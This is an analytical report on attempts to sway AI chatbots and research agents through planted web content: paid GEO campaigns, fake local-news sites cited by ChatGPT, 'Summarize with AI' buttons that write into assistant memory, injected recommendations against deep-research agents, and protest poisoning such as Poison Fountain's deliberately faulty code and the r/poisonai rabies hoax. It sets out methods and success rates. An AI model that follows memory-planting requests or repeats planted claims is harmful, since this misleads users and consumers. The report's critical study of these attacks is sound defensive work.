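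These are sales claims. A provider can publish large numbers of articles, but it can't control how the search engine ranks them or what the model repeats, so it can't honestly guarantee third place. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) reports that providers also claimed to manipulate the algorithms, but the Apollo-9 test involved only publishing articles.

#### What companies and regulators did

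ByteDance said that such systems had not affected its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said that they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That may be true, but a model that reasons well can still recommend a product that doesn't exist if its search results are full of praise for it. By August, according to Caixin Global, Alibaba had an experimental fact-checking feature in Qwen, and Tencent was using several layers of filtering in its Yuanbao chatbot.

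China had no rules specific to GEO when the programme aired. Cheng reports that the market regulator had promised more work on digital advertising, including AI-generated content, and that a trade association official proposed a "white list" of trusted sources. Five months later, a law professor said in Caixin that the definition of GEO abuse, who is liable for it and the penalties were still unsettled.

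A white list would keep out articles like the Apollo-9 reviews, but someone has to decide who goes on it. China Media Project argues that the risk to consumers is real, but that the Communist Party also uses fears of "AI poisoning" to justify its control of information. Four days before the programme, a senior political adviser warned in the party's newspaper about "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a phrase associated with hostile Western influence.

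### Campaigns for real clients

CCTV's test was a demonstration, so it doesn't show what paying clients get. The most detailed account of real campaigns comes from an executive at a leading GEO firm, whom Caixin Global cited in August 2026. He said listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before the companies publish their earnings. The vendor records how chatbots currently answer questions investors are likely to ask. It then writes material supporting the company's preferred story and posts it on sites that chatbots draw on for answers.

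Vendors charge about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,200) a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month. Some clients want to make bad news about themselves less visible, and others want to spread damaging information about a competitor. According to the executive, vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the earnings will see the tailored version.

A vendor cannot know this, because only the chatbot's operator can see what investors ask. At best, the vendor can try its own questions and count the favorable answers. The executive also has a commercial interest in making the service sound effective. His account is decent evidence that companies buy these campaigns, but not that the campaigns change what investors read.

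If vendors really record the answers before each campaign, they should easily be able to produce better evidence by recording them again afterwards and publishing both sets, ideally with the answers about a similar company that didn't buy a campaign. Caixin instead supports the story with Anthropic's finding that 250 malicious documents can skew a model, but that finding concerned training data, and these campaigns mostly rely on retrieval.

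### The hot-dog champion

Early in 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed that one person could manipulate AI tools without special software. He told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that he had started from a tip that this was easy. In 20 minutes he wrote an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist.

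According to the account quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking less than 24 hours later, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes said it might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to treat it more seriously.

Despite Schneier's title, the test almost certainly did not involve training data. A search engine can easily find a page within a day, but a company needs much longer to collect the page, train a model on it and release the model.

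Germain's question was also about as easy as possible to manipulate with a planted page. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed practically no searches for the subject. Chatbots had no honest ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists to use instead, so the test shows how fast retrieval works, but not how well a planted page competes with real ones. The Apollo-9 test is better evidence of how well planted pages compete, though CCTV's methods are harder to check.

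### Local news sites for candidates

In October 2026, less than two weeks before the American midterm elections, NPR reported on 37 websites that the digital security firm VisionHeight had linked to each other. Ten posed as local news outlets, and each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. Another ten carried opinion articles supporting the same candidates. Five more had names such as "Public Safety Democrats", and twelve covered individual states. A few of the people they promoted were running for nonpartisan offices, such as judgeships.

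The sites almost certainly have a common operator. All 37 were set up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. The ten supposed local outlets at first used identical descriptions, promising community stories "once a content-sourcing workflow exists". One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Michigan Democrat Sean McCann.

Whoever built the sites apparently wanted chatbots to read them. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI companies' crawlers, which many news organisations block, and many of their articles are written as questions and answers. Each site also has an llms.txt file, as the Hanover Institute's did, though a site may have one without its owner giving chatbots much thought. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found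 that a plugin had produced two thirds of them.

#### What ChatGPT and Gemini did with them

NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions about the ten House races. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers (51%), including 17 that cited the fake local news sites. When the reporters asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited the network every time. Gemini never cited it, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. Google search didn't list any of the sites on its first page of results.

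These figures come from one attempt at each question, and chatbots often answer the same question differently. NPR also asked only about races that the sites covered, so ChatGPT presumably cites the network in far less than half of its answers about American politics. But the sites were aimed at voters in those districts. The results for council races are more worrying, because a voter who wants to check the answer may find little other coverage.

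A chatbot can cite a site that didn't change its answer. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT began by saying McCann had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. It might have said something similar based on his campaign website. To find out, someone would have to ask the same questions many times with the network's pages removed from the search results, as GDI did with Kremlin-aligned sites.

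Oddly, Google's products repeated the hot-dog ranking but not the claims on these sites, while ChatGPT repeated both. The sites didn't reach the first page of Google's results, so Gemini may never have received their text. If so, the difference came from how the search engines ranked the pages, and Gemini's model was no more resistant to planted claims than ChatGPT's.

Nobody knows who runs the network. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign organisation for House races, denied involvement. JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates, said she wasn't behind the sites and didn't know who was. McCann and several Democratic fundraising groups didn't respond to NPR.

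### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

All of these campaigns have to appear in the search results each time someone asks a question. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies were trying to avoid this by adding entries to the notes an assistant keeps about its user.

Some companies put a button on their web pages, usually labelled "Summarize with AI", that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. The assistant receives this as if the visitor had typed it.

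Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email over 60 days and found at least 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. This count covers only links in email, so it probably leaves out many buttons on websites. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sells security products. Some developers offer free tools for making the buttons and advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

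These are counts of attempts. Microsoft demonstrated that a button could add a made-up website to an assistant's saved memories, but said the effect varied between assistants and had changed over time. In several cases, the company could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Microsoft invented its story of a finance chief who signs a huge contract because of a planted recommendation, although it insists in the post that the danger "isn't a thought experiment". Microsoft also sells the security software it suggests customers use to look for these links.

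#### Why a lasting note isn't learning

A note planted in an assistant's memory can influence the assistant for months, but it affects only one user and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. To influence a million people this way, a company needs each of them to click. If it had poisoned the parameters instead, it could have influenced users without any clicks, and they could not have removed that influence by deleting a note.

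A note may outlast poisoned parameters when an operator replaces its model, as operators often do. The operator may well carry users' notes over to the new model, but a change to the old model's parameters disappears unless the new model was trained on the same data.

### Planting text where research agents look

Deep-research agents answer a question by running many searches and writing a long report with sources. Zhang and colleagues found that the searches keep returning the same few pages, so a sentence planted on one of them may be retrieved for many questions. Anyone can post on many of these pages, such as Reddit threads. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

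The team tested three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 groups. The subjects included antivirus software, restaurants in Austin and how to cancel a cable contract. For each system and group, the team picked the user-written page that the system retrieved most often and added about 13 words to it recommending an invented product or business.

They didn't post anything online. Their software sat between the agent and the search engine and added the words whenever the chosen page appeared in the results. If the search didn't return the page, the agent saw nothing unusual. The chance that a report mentions the invented product is therefore

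$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

where $E$ means that the agent received the altered text and $M$ that its report named the product.

| System | Received the text | Named the product, if received | Named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the planted text in 38% to 51% of reports. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that named the product, counting only runs in which the agent received the text. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%.

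Once the agents had received the text, they named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that the models are more likely to discount claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the chosen page.

The planted sentence's thirteen words made up a large part of a search snippet, so there was little other text to dilute them. The attack also worked when the agents read entire Reddit threads. The team added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per group, at most 4% of the text the agent retrieved. Agents that received this text named the product 30% to 53% of the time.

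After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks on their groups, and changed their rules. The team then tested 460 questions adapted from such groups, using a made-up compound. Co-STORM named it in 46 reports, or 10%.

#### How far this applies to commercial agents

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' search records, while an outsider would have to guess them from ordinary searches. They also did not test how long a planted comment would stay up under Reddit's moderation, or how soon it would appear in search results.

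The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without putting false text on the live web, so they counted the pages those agents cited. User-written pages supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, which cited three such pages in 176 reports. An agent can use a page without citing it, but on this evidence a planted Reddit comment is much more likely to be used by Google's agent.

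The obvious defence is to ignore pages that anyone can edit. This makes reports worse, according to the paper's abstract, but Co-STORM's score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. The researchers argue that the scale doesn't capture the value of first-hand advice, which is plausible for restaurants, but losing that advice seems a minor loss for medical supplements.

The planted sentences had lower perplexity than ordinary Reddit posts, because a language model had written them and people on Reddit write less tidily. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would catch SUDO-style gibberish, but here it would remove the genuine posts and keep the advertisements.

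### How close these cases come to a backdoor

No one has shown that any of these attacks changed a model's parameters, and that includes the notes planted in assistants' memory.

The triggers are subjects that people ask about for their own reasons, such as smart wristbands or a House race. The name "Apollo-9" was more specific, but typing it would only have retrieved the planted articles, as with a Google bomb.

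As far as anyone has reported, the chatbots answered other questions normally. The sellers can't use the effect at will, because they benefit only when a shopper, an investor or a voter asks the right question.

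## Protest text aimed at AI crawlers, 2025 to 2026

Protesters publish text to waste AI crawlers' time or to make the models trained on it worse. Some run websites and mainly want the crawlers to stop visiting, while others object to AI itself. Firms that sell seeding, by contrast, want chatbots to repeat their clients' claims.

### Why site owners fight back

Every page that a crawler requests uses some of the site owner's computing power and bandwidth. According to LWN, a news site for Linux programmers, considerate crawler operators try to limit this. Common Crawl, for example, copies pages once and shares them, so owners don't have to serve the same pages to everyone who wants the data. LWN's editor, who posts as corbet, called the load on his site "beyond unsustainable" and expected to need active defences to keep it online. Someone replied that he should expect requests from thousands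 of addresses, which makes a crawler hard to block.

Site owners can list the pages they want crawlers to avoid in a public file called robots.txt, but nothing forces a crawler to obey it. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026), a site owner's essay, complains that most bots ignore the file and that Meta's and Anthropic's bots had just sent waves of pointless requests. Many owners also resent companies that take their work without permission or payment.

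### Mazes for crawlers

Crawlers discover pages by following links. Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, traps them by generating pages that link only to more generated pages, and it responds slowly to waste their time. Site operators can also have it fill the pages with babble, in the hope that somebody will train a model on it.

In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an online discussion, one owner describes using a similar program called iocaine on a small company's site. It sent crawlers that ignored robots.txt into an endless maze of invented words, gibberish and fake news written by a small language model. The maze drew about 6 million requests in two weeks, or five per second.

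Slides for a July 2026 meeting of the IETF, which develops internet standards, report more than 600 million requests to a much larger trap, a set of fake archives with tens of billions of possible addresses. The software used the date and title in each address to choose from lists of prewritten content. Each address therefore always produced the same page, as on a real site, without the server having to store billions of pages.

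These figures show that crawlers requested the pages, but not that anyone trained a model on them. Whether anyone did hardly matters to an owner who only wants to keep crawlers busy and away from the real content.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, introduced a milder version called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. It sends misbehaving crawlers to AI-written pages unrelated to the site. The pages present real scientific facts because Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation. A maze doesn't need false text to waste a crawler's time, so false text is useful only to people who also want to damage the models.

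### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain began in January 2026. In a statement on their website, quoted by Futurism, its organisers agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and add that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the project. According to Red Hot Cyber, the technology news site The Register reported that five people were involved and that some worked for major American AI companies. 24sata's Croatian article *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’* treats this as unverified, and no one seems to have confirmed it since. The project doesn't prove inside knowledge, since anyone could get a language model to write faulty code.

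Poison Fountain works like this:

1. A site owner adds links to the site's pages that human visitors can't see.
2. A crawler follows one of the links.
3. The site fetches a text from Poison Fountain and passes it to the crawler as if it were the site's own.

The text is mostly computer code with deliberate mistakes. When atomic128 posted *Poison Fountain* on the forum Hacker News, one participant copied a sample that was supposed to calculate how large the Earth looks from a satellite. The correct formula for half the angle that the Earth fills is

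$$\theta = \arcsin\frac{R}{R+h}$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, and $h$ is the satellite's height. The sample gave the radius as 7,381 km and subtracted the height instead of adding it.

A developer could easily catch the second mistake. Subtracting the height makes the fraction larger than 1, which has no arcsine, so the program stops with an error. The wrong radius is more dangerous because, if it were the only mistake, the program would run normally and give an angle of 68.5° for a satellite at 552 km, when the right answer is 67.0°.

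#### How sites take part

*Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin by a developer outside the project, adds the hidden links to forums and shows them only to visitors who haven't logged in. By default, it also lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt, so crawlers that obey the file never collect them. This is fair to the operators of those crawlers, but it should also keep the text out of Common Crawl.

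Site owners also take a risk. The plugin's developer warns them that they are trusting and forwarding whatever Poison Fountain generates. The plugin reduces this risk by accepting only text and serving it in a plain format, but owners still can't check every page in advance.

The project's Reddit community hopes to serve crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, almost as much text as the largest model in the 250-document study trained on. But the target only covers downloads, and crawlers could discard all of the text. Nobody appears to have published how much crawlers have downloaded so far, whether any of it entered a training set, or whether it made any model worse.

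### The rabies story

Members of another Reddit community, r/poisonai, write absurd news stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the community started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its stories claim, for example, that blue whales are orange and that watering a brick can make a house grow.

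In June 2026 members posted that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies on the 5th and President Donald Trump on the 7th. In the posts, Vance had bitten Trump after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the president the bite would give him superpowers. According to Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit*, members posted dozens of messages about Vance's death and scolded AI models that correctly called the claim false.

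WKNA49, a website that imitates a local newsroom, then published the story as news. By 25 June, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI feature, Search Assist, was returning a short answer that said Trump had died. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. According to Gândul, the ABC report covered a real rabies case in Ohio and mentioned neither man. The Brave browser's AI assistant also repeated the story.

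It isn't clear who runs WKNA49 or whether the activists planned its part in this. Gândul describes it as a site with automated content that had copied several of the group's jokes. The original posts were easy to recognise as jokes (one gave Vance's age as 205), but the article looked more like news. It misled a journalist. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 an "official news channel".

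A screenshot of the false answer shows that someone typed "when did trump die of rabies". The question assumes that he did, and presumably no pages answered it before the hoax, so it fell into a data void. AdNews reports that the answer also appeared when people asked whether the president was dead. This would be a more serious failure, because many reliable pages showed that he was alive, but AdNews doesn't give the exact wording of those questions.

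DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It corrected the answer and promised changes. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts "clearly satire".

#### Did a model learn the story?

Press reports described the incident in terms of training. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the story. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, listed "poisoned training or input data" as the cause without specifying which.

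This was almost certainly retrieval manipulation. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and writes its answers from the sources it cites. In this case, it cited the page that contained the story.

The dates also fit retrieval much better than training. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists five outside models that DuckDuckGo used. At least three of them, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, so their original training can't have included a story from June 2026. The false answer could have come from training only if a developer had collected the posts, retrained a model and delivered it to DuckDuckGo in less than three weeks.

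DuckDuckGo's quick correction is weaker evidence, because a company can also block one bad answer without changing the model. Asking the same model the question with web search turned off would have been a better test.

In *When the Internet Lies to AI*, Ferdinand (2026), who works in cybersecurity, also found no evidence that the model's parameters had changed and argued that the model may have worked correctly with bad material. This slightly understates the fault in DuckDuckGo's system, which combined a fake news site with an article about something else and presented the result as fact.

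The posts could still end up in later models' training data, but those models would probably also learn from the news coverage explaining that the story was a hoax.

### The case for poisoning as protest

Poison Fountain's organisers argue that regulation alone can't stop a technology that is already available worldwide. "What's left is weapons", one of them told The Register. Some people in atomic128's discussion had more modest hopes. One thought making AI worse for a while would gain time for other action. Another thought poison might push companies to pay for data instead of taking it, which was also an aim of Nightshade's makers.

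Stuff (2026) republished an article that calls data poisoning a modern version of civil disobedience and sabotage. The article mentions Rosa Parks, who refused to sit at the back of a segregated bus, and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes.

Rosa Parks is a poor comparison for Poison Fountain. She broke the rule openly, and the people who boycotted the buses accepted most of the inconvenience themselves. Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous, and other people would have to deal with the faulty code. The salt example is a closer comparison because both the guests and the employer got the salt.

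Wilkowski (2026) accepts in *AI poisoning* that people can often manipulate models successfully, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content.

### Would it work?

Several people in the Hacker News discussion expected AI companies to filter out the poison. One said that large companies have divisions devoted to data quality, and another that statistical tests can detect text with unusual patterns of words. This is convincing for mazes of random words, but less so for fluent code with a wrong number in it, which is statistically much like correct code. The HALFLIFE study found that filters removed most of the pages with planted comments, but the comments were English sentences, so the result is weak evidence about whether faulty code would survive.

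Developers can also run the code and discard programs that crash, which would remove the satellite sample. They can download as many examples as they like from Poison Fountain and train a detector on them, as the LightShed team did with Nightshade. The forum plugin's poisoned pages are even easier to detect because their addresses all contain "/dpf/".

The organisers also took the 250-document study as confirmation that models are easy to corrupt, but that study tested a different attack, in which every planted document contained the same trigger and the same kind of response. A Hacker News commenter asked how constantly changing poison could achieve anything so specific.

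Noticeably damaging a model would probably take far more than 250 faulty programs. Errors such as a wrong radius in one program and a reversed sign in another don't reinforce a single pattern, and the model also trains on a great deal of correct code.

### Who would be harmed?

24sata points out that if the poison worked, it would harm everyone who relies on AI for search, summaries or automation, as well as the companies. On Hacker News, one participant worried about people who ask chatbots for medical advice. Others replied that relying on a chatbot for this was already unsafe, and that the sooner people lost trust in such answers, the better.

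That reply would be stronger if the errors were obvious. People stop trusting a chatbot that constantly produces nonsense, but users have no warning when a program is wrong by 1.5°.

The objections that poisoning is ineffective and that it harms users partly conflict, because poison that filters remove doesn't harm users. But enough errors could survive to hurt some people without making any company change its plans. A site owner who traps crawlers that ignore robots.txt has a better case, especially if the trap contains nothing false. The trap gives the owner some relief from the crawlers even if it never affects a model.

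### How close these cases come to a backdoor

No one has shown that mazes, Poison Fountain or r/poisonai changed any model's parameters. Poison Fountain also has no trigger. Its organisers want to make models worse in general, so even if they fully succeeded, the affected models would fail the test of normal behaviour.

The rabies story came closer in one respect, because for a while anyone could get the false answer by asking the right question. But that answer came from a planted page retrieved in response to the question, and it stopped appearing when DuckDuckGo corrected the result.
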